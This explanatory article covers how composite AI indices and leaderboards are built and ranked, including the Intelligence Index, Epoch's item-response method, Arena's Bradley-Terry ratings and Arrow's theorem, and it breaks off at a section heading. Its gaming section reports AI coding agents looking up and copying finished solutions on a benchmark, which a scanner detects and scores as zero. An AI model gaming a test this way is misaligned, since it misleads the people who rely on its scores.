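# Composite indices and leaderboards in machine learning, and how scores are gamed

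## What is an index, what is a leaderboard, and how do they differ?

Machine learning programs learn a skill from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Reading such a program's code doesn't show how good it is, so researchers test it and compare the result with those of other programs. They publish these comparisons mainly as leaderboards and indices. A leaderboard is a public, updated ranking of competing systems by some score. An index is a rule that combines several measurements, called its components, into one number, which its publisher offers as a stand-in for some broader property, such as intelligence or autonomy. Both kinds of score influence which improvements count as progress, which gives developers a reason to raise them. Developers can do this by building a better system or by other means, which people in the field call gaming.

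Developers build a system from training data, such as correctly labelled photographs or a large body of text. They then measure it on test data, which they did not use in training. They keep the two separate because a program can memorise its training data. A program that has stored a million labelled photographs will label all of them correctly but may still fail on a new one. In a held-out test, the organisers withhold the test items from developers until scoring, and sometimes afterwards too.

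A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A model earns credit when its short answer exactly matches the stored answer, and researchers treat the total as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning.

### One example of each

The best-known leaderboard in image recognition came from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that started in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Every entrant trained on the same set of about 1.2 million photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories. The organisers used a private test set for the official score (*Ristretto*, 2016), while researchers could check their own progress on a separate validation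 set. A program could make five guesses for each image, and the usual score, the top-5 error, was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017. A trained person gets about 5% wrong. With so little room left for improvement, the organisers retired the classification contest. First place could depend on a small difference. In 2014, a network called GoogLeNet won with an error of 6.7%, against 7.3% for its closest rival.

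The Intelligence Index, by contrast, is a weighted average of a model's results on nine benchmarks, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models (the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants), released version 5 on 27 October 2026. One benchmark consists of 132 changes to real open-source software, another of 40 research-level physics problems, and another of 1,000 exam questions. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57, both at their highest effort setting. Each score applies to a model at a particular setting. At its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 and costs about a tenth as much per task.

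The total also doesn't show how a model did on each test. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had the highest score on one of the two coding tests but a total of only 46.

### A measuring rule and a public contest

An index is a rule for measuring a model, and it can be applied to one model alone. A leaderboard is a public contest, so it needs at least two entrants. The same page of numbers can be both, because an index becomes a leaderboard as soon as somebody sorts its values and publishes the order, as Artificial Analysis does. The headline of its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the new model's rank but not its score. That model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, and Claude Opus 5.5, by then at 59, and ranked behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A leaderboard can also rank models on a single test, without an index, as ImageNet's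 did.

The table compares the two in their pure forms.

| | Index | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher claims | This system has this much of a property | This system stands above or below those |
| When a new system enters | Older values stay the same while the rule does | Every system it beats drops a place |
| Who chooses tasks and weights | The publisher, who can revise both | The organiser, who often sets one task and needs no weights |
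| Who submits | Often nobody: the publisher picks the systems and runs the tests | The competitors |
| What a one-point gap means | One unit on the publisher's scale, within one version of the rule | Depends on the score behind the order; one place can be a large gain or a tiny one |
| Where an outsider could intervene | In the components, each worth only its weight | In the entry, the number of tries, the test items or, where people vote, the votes |

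Actual scoreboards don't always fit this distinction. AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, is scored partly by comparing models with each other. Language models judge two models' work on the same office project, and Artificial Analysis converts the verdicts into relative ratings. Such ratings can shift when new models are added. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, which prevents later additions from changing older totals.

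The rule changes often. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model at 61, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 of the index then swapped in new tests, and the two models tied at 53, according to a company announcement archived by the newsletter The Code. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra scored 57. These changes in score came from changes to the index, so plotting 61, 53 and 57 on one chart would wrongly suggest that the model got worse and then partly recovered. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

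Within one version, a point has a definite size. The 40 physics problems carry 10% of the total, so a model that solves four more of them gains one point overall. The published scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were one point apart in October. Changes in marking can move a total by as much. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer model for checking answers in an August update, most totals shifted by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

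The weights also limit how much an outsider can gain by gaming a single benchmark. One of the nine, a test on long professional documents, carries 5% of the total, so even a model with a stolen answer key could gain at most five points from it. Benchmarks with private test sets or held-out answers make up 60% of version 5 by weight. An outsider also has less control than a competitor in an ordinary contest, who at least controls the entry.

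### What a score is evidence for

People read scores to learn about an underlying property, such as a program's ability to write working software or recognise what is in a photograph. Psychologists call this property the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects it rather than something else. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality.

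Benchmark builders often give no evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined the property they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

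Artificial Analysis has described its index in two ways. At the launch of version 5, the company called it a composite measure of "model capabilities across tasks reflecting real-world usage today". In its methodology, the company describes the index as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence" and cautions that it may not suit every use. These are different properties, and the meaning of "intelligence" is highly contested. A model could handle much of today's office work and still lack much of what people mean by intelligence. The tests are also mostly text-based and in English.

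Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, work out what it takes to get from a score to a property. Their starting point is strict. Taken alone, a benchmark result shows how a model performed on that dataset under that scoring rule. For a model f and n test items it is an average:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an item, such as a photograph, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty the scoring rule gives the model's answer f(xᵢ). The smallest step beyond this is to infer the expected error, the model's average penalty on new items from the same source, and even that requires three assumptions. The model must be independent of the test items, so nobody may have trained it on them. The items must be independent draws from one fixed source. There must also be enough of them. This third assumption was a problem in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017,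 in which 160 entries used survey data to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. When researchers resampled the test set, the top entry for predicting school grades changed in more than half of the resamples.

Wider claims need more assumptions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as

M(F) ∧ A → I

Any inference from measurements of a set of models also depends on assumptions. To infer from a model's low ImageNet error that it is good at recognising images in general, we have to assume external validity, meaning that its performance holds up on other collections of images and under other sensible scoring rules. We also have to assume content validity, meaning that ImageNet's categories and scoring rule represent the task. There are several reasons to doubt content validity. Of the 1,000 categories, 120 are breeds of dog. Roughly a fifth of the images have several plausible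 labels, but the answer key allows only one. Under the top-5 rule, a program that sees a miniature schnauzer gets full credit if it guesses the right breed plus four unrelated things, such as a tiger and a shovel, but no credit if it guesses two other kinds of schnauzer but not the right one. A buyer who picks a system by its score must also assume that the scoring rule weighs mistakes as the buyer would.

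They conclude that ImageNet error rates do not carry over reliably to other image collections, but the order of the models mostly does. The contest therefore supported claims about how models rank much better than claims about how large their error rates are. If that pattern holds more widely, an index is harder to defend than a leaderboard, because an index value is a claim about amount.

On one account, validity is a property of the test itself, which either tracks what it is meant to measure or doesn't. Freiesleben and Zezulka instead apply validity to the interpretation of the score, which seems more useful for composite scores. On their view, the Intelligence Index could be a sound basis for choosing an English-language office assistant but a poor one for judging a model's intelligence.

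### From one test to many

Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of the contest format in a 1959 thesis on handwritten character recognition, and he shared his dataset with other researchers by mail. DARPA, the US defence research agency, made the format a norm in the late 1980s. After years of funding grand promises that came to little, it asked for concrete tasks, public training data and unseen test data. MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of handwritten digits, and later ImageNet's classification contest each measured one task with one number. As programs appeared that could attempt many tasks, GLUE (2018) averaged results over nine language tasks, and SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder ones. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, used no answer key and computed ratings from visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. Today's composite indices combine exam questions, software tests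 and ratings from head-to-head comparisons in a single total. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that DARPA took up benchmarks to get away from sweeping claims about general intelligence, while researchers now base sweeping claims about general abilities on benchmark scores.

### Improvement, specialisation and gaming

A score may rise because the system has improved. One way to check is to look for the same gain on another dataset. Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt did this with ImageNot, an alternative to ImageNet. They took six learning methods that had raised ImageNet scores and trained them from scratch on ImageNot. The methods brought similar gains there, so their benefits were not limited to ImageNet.

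A high score can also come from legitimate specialisation. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, far outperformed all earlier methods at CASP, a contest for such programs, and its makers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in a Nobel Prize in 2024. AlphaFold is useless for most other purposes, but this doesn't undermine its score, because CASP tests only protein structure prediction. The score would be misleading only if someone read it as a sign of broad scientific ability.

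Gaming means raising a score or rank without a matching improvement in the underlying property. The more a score matters, the more reason people have to game it. This is the idea behind Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. FrontierCode 2.0, the benchmark with the 132 software changes, guards against one form of gaming. Its tasks come from real open-source projects, so an AI agent (a model that works through a task with tools) might find a finished solution and copy it. A scanner checks the record of each attempt, and Artificial Analysis gives a zero to any attempt that the scanner flags for looking up the solution. Copying counts as gaming even if nobody told the agent to cheat. A programmer who reused an existing fix might be doing the job well, but the FrontierCode score is meant to measure the ability to produce the change,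 and a copied answer is no evidence of that ability.

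## How is an index calculated, and which choices are built into it?

To build an index, a publisher chooses the components, puts their scores on a common scale, decides how much each should count, and combines them into one number. Each step has several defensible options, so a careful publisher then runs a sensitivity analysis, varying these choices to see how much the results change. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) notes that the fullest guide to these options is the OECD's handbook on composite indicators.

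### The same scores, different winners

Suppose three systems take two tests, each marked out of 100. The table shows three ways to combine their scores, all with equal weights.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Mean after min-max rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 70 | 58 | 64 | 63.7 | 0.70 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 55 | 54.8 | 0.50 |

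The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, puts A one point ahead of B. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so A gets √(90 × 40) = 60 and B gets √(70 × 58) = 63.7, which puts B first.

The two means differ in how much compensation they allow, that is, how far strength on one component can make up for weakness on another. The arithmetic mean gives a point on either test the same value, so A's 20-point lead on the first test outweighs its 18-point deficit on the second. The geometric mean depends on proportions. A's score on the first test is 29% higher than B's, but B's score on the second is 45% higher than A's, so B wins. A system that scores zero on either test has a geometric mean of zero, whatever its other score. Which mean is better depends on the use. A's weak second score doesn't matter to someone who will only give A the work it's good at, but for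 a job that needs both skills, the arithmetic mean gives A too high a score.

B also wins if the publisher first puts the scores on a common scale. This step, normalisation, is unavoidable when components come in different units, such as percentages and seconds. A common method is min-max rescaling, which turns the lowest score on each test into 0 and the highest into 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

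Scores on the first test range over 40 points and scores on the second over 20, so after rescaling, a raw point on the second test counts twice as much as one on the first. Equal weights on the rescaled scores are therefore equivalent to weights of one-third and two-thirds on the raw scores. The result also depends on which other systems are included. Without C, A and B would each be best on one test and worst on the other, so they would tie at 0.5.

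Small changes in the weights can also change the ranking. With the arithmetic mean, B overtakes A when the first test's weight drops from 50% to 47%. A publisher can avoid combining scores on different scales by counting wins, as the mean win rate does, but all three systems tie on that measure. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, also limits what any rule that uses only the order of the scores can achieve.

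Wong and colleagues, all affiliated with a company that sells AI cost tools, built an index of how efficiently organisations spend money on AI. They tried to avoid the argument over weights by using the "benefit of the doubt" method, in which a program finds the weights that give each organisation its best possible score, on the condition that no organisation scores above 1 under the same weights. This means a low score can't be blamed on unfavourable weights. The drawback is that perfect scores are easy to get. Of the 39 organisations, 7 got one, several with nearly all the weight on a single measure. In the example above, all three systems would score a perfect 1, with all the weight on the first test for A, all of it on the second for C, and a split of about 47 to 53 for B.

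### Inside the Intelligence Index

The latest version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026 and differs from version 5.0 only in that it grades the physics problems more robustly. The index has ten components from nine benchmarks, because Artificial Analysis splits one benchmark into two.

| Category | Component | What earns credit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
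| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | A high rating against other models on 91 office tasks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Objectives completed in 657 business workflows, with zero for breaking a guardrail | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers about long documents that meet every criterion | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software, with zero for failing any blocking check | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks that pass every test | 10% |
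| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks that pass every test | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Correct answers to 40 physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Correct answers to 3,000 factual questions | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | A low rate of false answers | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Correct answers to 1,000 exam questions | 10% |

Nine of the components are already percentages, so the company multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results. AA-Briefcase is different because it produces an Elo rating, a number that goes up with wins and down with losses, as in chess. The company converts it with the formula

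clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

in which "clamp" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The highest rating at the launch of version 5 was Claude Sonnet 5.5's 1812. This converts to 0.656 and adds 9.8 points to that model's total. A gap of 100 rating points is worth 0.75 points on the index.

The company chose the numbers 500 and 2,000. If it divided by 1,500 instead of 2,000, the same gap in ratings would count a third more. The ratings also depend on the statistical method used to calculate them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis adopted a method that accounts for differences in the quality of the judges. The ratings shifted, although the order of the models mostly stayed the same. Such a shift barely affects a plain ranking, but it can change an index, which uses the size of each rating.

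Percentages have choices built into them too. GDP.pdf counts an answer only if it meets every criterion for the task, and each task has about 13. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 only about 25% of the time. The company also calculates the average share of criteria met, on which the same model would score 90%.

The index gives separate credit for not hallucinating, where hallucinating means giving a false answer instead of declining. This rewards a model for declining questions it can't answer, whereas under accuracy alone it would lose nothing by guessing. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would earn nothing for accuracy and the full five points for not hallucinating.

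The weights have changed with the publisher's priorities. Version 4.1, in June 2026, raised tasks for AI agents to 34% of the total and cut general knowledge to 18%. Version 5 returned to four equal categories. Tests with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because a test moves the totals more when models' scores on it are far apart. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, each count for 15%. On the launch scores that Artificial Analysis published, GPT-6 Astra beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 42% to 28% on FrontierCode and by 63% to 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science. FrontierCode therefore added 2.1 points to the gap between them on the index, and Terminal-Bench-Science added 7.5.

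The choice of components had a larger effect on the closely watched gap between the leader and the best open-weights model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. In version 4.3, the gap was 3 points. In version 5, it was 12 points, and the best open-weights model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had announced the weights but not yet released them. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader, gained 3.75 points on Kimi from Terminal-Bench-Science and 3.1 from HLE-Diamond, two tests added in version 5 that together account for more than half of the gap. Terminal-Bench 4.0, the coding test that Kimi led, was in both versions. Much of the wider gap therefore reflects the new components rather than a sudden decline in open models.

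Even the choice of questions within a test can widen the gaps between models' scores. The physics component uses 40 problems from a set of 70, because Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. If two models both solved all 30 dropped problems, an 11-point gap between them on the remaining 40 would be about 6 points on the full 70.

### Compensation in practice

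The index scores tasks strictly within each component. An agent that completes a business workflow but breaks one guardrail gets zero for that task, and software that fails a single test earns nothing on Terminal-Bench. But the company then takes the arithmetic mean of the component scores, so a strong category can make up for a very weak one.

Raschka's (2026) online gallery of language-model designs shows the category scores behind some totals. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge. The average is 26.0, which is also its official total. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would get the same total, despite scoring twice as high in science and much lower in knowledge work. With a geometric mean, Mistral Large 4 would score 23.7 and the other model would still score 26. Raschka advises against reconstructing totals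 from the category scores, because the official total uses the frozen AA-Briefcase rating and can differ slightly from a reconstructed one.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, which use many of the same tests but weight them by how often each ability comes up in the profession's tasks. Completing workflows across business apps makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index and 5% of the legal index. Non-hallucination makes up 5% of the strategy and operations index and 15% of the legal index, since an invented court case can do serious damage in law. The same model can therefore rightly score differently for different jobs, which is a good reason to look at the components before relying on the general total.

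### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, doesn't set weights by hand. Its Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a statistical procedure works out how much each score reveals about a model. The procedure comes from item response theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

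expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. It approaches 100% for much more capable models and 0% for much weaker ones.

The slope controls how quickly a benchmark's expected score rises with a model's capability. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At a capability of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but over a narrower range. Its expected score rises from 20% to 80% within about 13 points of capability,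 compared with about 35 for WeirdML.

In this system, a benchmark's influence depends on the model. One extra point of capability adds about five percentage points to the expected ARC-AGI score near the middle of the curve, but only one when the expected score is 95%. A score near the top or bottom of a test's range is therefore weak evidence of exactly how capable a model is. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common range. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight.

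The same formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test and a new model scores 50% on a new test. On their own, these results don't show which model is better. But suppose a third model scored 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts this model's capability 10 points above the old test's difficulty and 10 points below the new test's. The new test is therefore 20 points harder, and the new model is 20 points more capable than the old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked around 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, using existing results.

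The comparison depends on the linking models' scores being accurate. If the third model had been trained on the new test's answers and scored 50% on it, the new test would look only 10 points harder than the old one. The new model would lose half of its lead, although it had not changed. With many linking models, one misleading score distorts the comparison less, but an error that affects most of them would not average out.

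The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change the expected scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope wouldn't change them either. Epoch therefore has to choose where the scale sits and how large a point is, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

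Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gets a range of plausible values for each. It publishes the average and a 90% interval. The two reference models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the research behind the method, and some of its researchers took part. Epoch AI describes the index itself as its own independent product.

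The distances on a scale can be unreliable even when the scale is estimated from data. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a similar method to measure model quality and estimated that AI prices for a given level of quality had fallen by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that test items or answers may have been in the training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed (0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of the original estimate, because removing the benchmarks changed the distances between models, which the price calculation depends on.

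### Is one dimension enough?

Epoch's formula gives each model a single capability value, and a higher value always means a higher expected score on every benchmark. This doesn't hold when people take the tests too. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single number for each test-taker can reproduce both results.

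This matters even when the index compares only AI models, because Epoch also found a second dimension in their scores, which it nicknamed "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies a model's capability. Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of its index for software engineering and mathematics.

A 2026 extension of the index scores each test-taker on four abilities, named after the tests that depend on them most: fluid intelligence for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities for long practical tasks, and "legacy QA" for older sets of questions. The best AI models scored higher than every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but they were still behind individual experts on abstract puzzles. The four-ability version also predicted held-out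 scores much better.

The more detailed result fits the scores better, but it relies more on the researchers' judgement because the data are sparse. They had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the four abilities only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

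Using four dimensions still allows compensation, because the formula adds up the abilities for each benchmark, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a task requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

### Testing an index against its own choices

Composite indices of countries are much older than chatbot leaderboards, and the methods for testing them are more developed. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* scores 135 countries on how they govern AI (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026). Its independent preliminary statistical audit in 2026 was based on an adapted version of a tool that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has for auditing such indices.

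The index combines 38 indicators. Researchers collect evidence on AI policy and civil society, and take figures on broader conditions, such as the rule of law, from other organisations. They put almost all the indicators on a scale from 0 to 100. For policy indicators, 0 and 100 correspond to the lowest and highest marks the scoring rules allow, so one country's score doesn't depend on the others. For the outside figures, they correspond to the worst and best countries in the sample. The final calculation is

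score = (0.6 × policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × broader conditions) × penalty factor

The weights originated in an exercise where members of the index's team divided 100 points among its parts. Civil society gets only 10%, partly because the team considers its influence on policy indirect and partly because the data are less comparable between countries. A low weight can therefore reflect doubts about the measurement as well as a view that the part is less important.

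The penalty takes 4% off the score of a government that has used one AI system posing an unacceptable risk to human rights or democracy, and 10% off the score of one with four or more such cases. It is applied as a multiplier at the end, so a country can't avoid it by doing well elsewhere, but a high enough raw score can still outweigh it. A country with a raw score of 80 and four documented cases ends up with 72, ahead of a country with no cases and a score of 70.

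The auditors recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. They combined seven methods of normalisation with three sets of weights and two kinds of mean, which gives 42 versions, and added five methods that use only the order of the countries. They also checked how strongly the indicators correlated. Ideally, indicators correlate positively but not too strongly, because two that are nearly identical count the same thing twice. The indicator for fairness and non-discrimination had a correlation of 0.93 with the score of its dimension, which made it somewhat redundant. The team kept equal weights anyway, for simplicity and ease of communication.

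Norway came first in every version used for the published rank intervals. Ranks further down were less certain. China was 42nd, with an interval from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa was 77th, with an interval from 48th to 79th. Even among the versions with linear scaling, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. Leaving out a single indicator had much less effect. Removing the most influential one, the share of low-carbon electricity, shifted countries by a combined total of only 34 places.

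Geometric means changed the ranking most, because many countries have at least one zero or very low score. This happened even though the auditors had reduced the effect by adding 50 to each score before taking the mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. In the example with A, B and C, this adjustment would cut B's lead over A from 3.7 points to 1.6. Readers also can't tell from a label such as "geometric mean" whether such an adjustment was made.

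The published intervals leave out the versions that use geometric means or methods based only on order. They are calculated from 15 versions with linear scaling and arithmetic means, after dropping each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues argue that this choice matches the index's own method and is easier to interpret. But it also excludes the versions that disagreed most with the official ranking, so the intervals understate how much a country's rank depends on the decision to let high scores offset low ones.

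When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point. It was four points ahead on FrontierCode and four points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, so moving ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would cut its lead by 0.8 points and leave the two models almost level.

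## How does a leaderboard rank systems, and how stable is the order?

People read a leaderboard more for the order than for the gaps between scores. Like an index value, the order depends on the rule that produces it. Organisers mainly use three rules. They sort competitors by a single score, count how often each one beats the others across many tasks, or fit ratings to people's votes between pairs of answers.

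### Sorting by a single score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software engineering tasks from 12 code repositories. Its leaderboard ranks entries by the share of tasks they solve, and each entry is a language model together with the software that runs it. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard with 173 entries. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and the next had 78.8%.

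Under this rule, an entry's score depends only on its own results, so a newcomer can push existing entries down a place but can't change their order relative to each other. The rule needs a single score, so an organiser who wants to cover several skills must first combine the scores for those skills, which involves all the choices of building an index. Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. The joint leaders each solved 396 tasks, and the entry in third place solved 394.

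### Counting wins

The mean win rate is how often a system beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. With n tasks and m systems, each system has n(m − 1) chances to win, one for each rival on each task, so

mean win rate = wins / (n(m − 1))

HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, uses this rule. The suite is now in maintenance mode, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The rule uses only the order of the systems on each task, so a task with widely spread scores can't dominate the result, but a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by forty points.

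### Fitting ratings to votes

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors ask their own questions, then vote for one of two anonymous answers or declare a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Experts who judged a sample of the same answers agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time, so the votes are noisy but informative.

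Models on the site don't all face the same opponents, so a simple share of wins would favour those with easy ones. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a coefficient, ξ, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a rival's strength in place of a benchmark's difficulty, and it again depends only on the difference between the two values.

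Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 70 of 100, and A and C are never compared. A gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41 between A and B fits the first result exactly, and a gap of ln(70/30) = 0.85 between B and C fits the second. A is then 1.25 ahead of C, so the formula predicts that A would win 78% of comparisons with C.

Now suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 65 of 100. No three coefficients can reproduce all three results. The procedure picks the coefficients that make the observed votes most likely, with gaps of 0.21 between A and B and 0.63 between B and C. These predict that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time and A beats C 70% of the time. Every prediction is five points off because the formula places all three systems on one scale.

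When the results don't fit one scale, the ratings depend on how often the site shows each pair. If it showed A against C ten times as often, and A still won 65% of the time, A's lead over B would shrink from 0.21 to 0.12, even though voters' preferences hadn't changed. Arena shows some models, such as new and leading ones, more often than others. To correct for this, it weights each vote by the inverse of the pair's chance of appearing. In the example, each vote between A and C would count a tenth as much, and A's lead would return to 0.21.

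Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, states that this reweighting keeps scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. But the ratings also assume that the voters and their questions fairly represent the people and uses a reader cares about, and reweighting can't ensure that. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Private testing can add another bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows that a developer that tries several variants and publishes only the best will tend to publish a score inflated by luck.

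Arena's scores look like chess ratings, and the site once used Elo. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients because they are better for statistical estimation. Elo gives recent results more weight, while Bradley-Terry counts old and new votes equally and treats each model's strength as fixed, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026). Fixed strength is a better assumption for a model that stays the same after release than for a chess player who is still improving.

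A leaderboard also uses one scale for users with different tastes. In simulations based on Arena data, *Pluralistic Leaderboards* found that the standard ranking method can leave a large group of users preferring some lower-ranked model to every model near the top.

### Tasks as voters

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares ranking models across many tasks to an election, in which the models are the candidates and each task is a voter who ranks them. A benchmark that averages scores uses cardinal aggregation, which combines the scores themselves. The mean win rate is a form of ordinal aggregation, which combines only the order of the models on each task.

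A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 implies that, with three or more models, no ordinal rule can meet four conditions most people would want. If every task puts A above B, the final ranking should too. No single task should determine the result by itself. The order of A and B should depend only on how the tasks order those two, not on which other models take part. The rule should also produce a consistent ranking however the tasks rank the models.

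The mean win rate fails the third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Zhang and Hardt show this by adding a fourth model to a comparison of three models on nine tasks.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models, best first | Order after Model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, Model 1 beats Model 2 on six tasks and Model 3 on four, for a total of 10 wins. Model 2 also has 10, and Model 3 has 7. Zhang and Hardt compare each model with itself as well, so they divide by 27 instead of 18, which lowers every win rate but doesn't affect the order. Models 1 and 2 tie at 10/27.

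Model 4 loses to Model 2 on all nine tasks but to Model 1 on only six. Model 2 therefore rises to 19/36 and Model 1 to 16/36. (Zhang and Hardt print 17/36 for Model 1, but its wins add up to 6 + 4 + 6 = 16. The conclusion is the same either way.) Model 2 now leads, although the order of Models 1 and 2 has not changed on any task and Model 1 still beats Model 2 on six of the nine.

An obvious fix is to compare the models in pairs and rank the one that wins on more tasks higher. Adding a new model then doesn't affect how the existing pairs compare. But in this example, Model 1 beats Model 2 by six tasks to three, Model 2 beats Model 3 by seven to two, and Model 3 beats Model 1 by five to four. These results form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. Averaging the scores avoids both problems because it uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order, but it only makes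 sense if a point on one task is comparable with a point on another.

### Diverse benchmarks have less stable rankings

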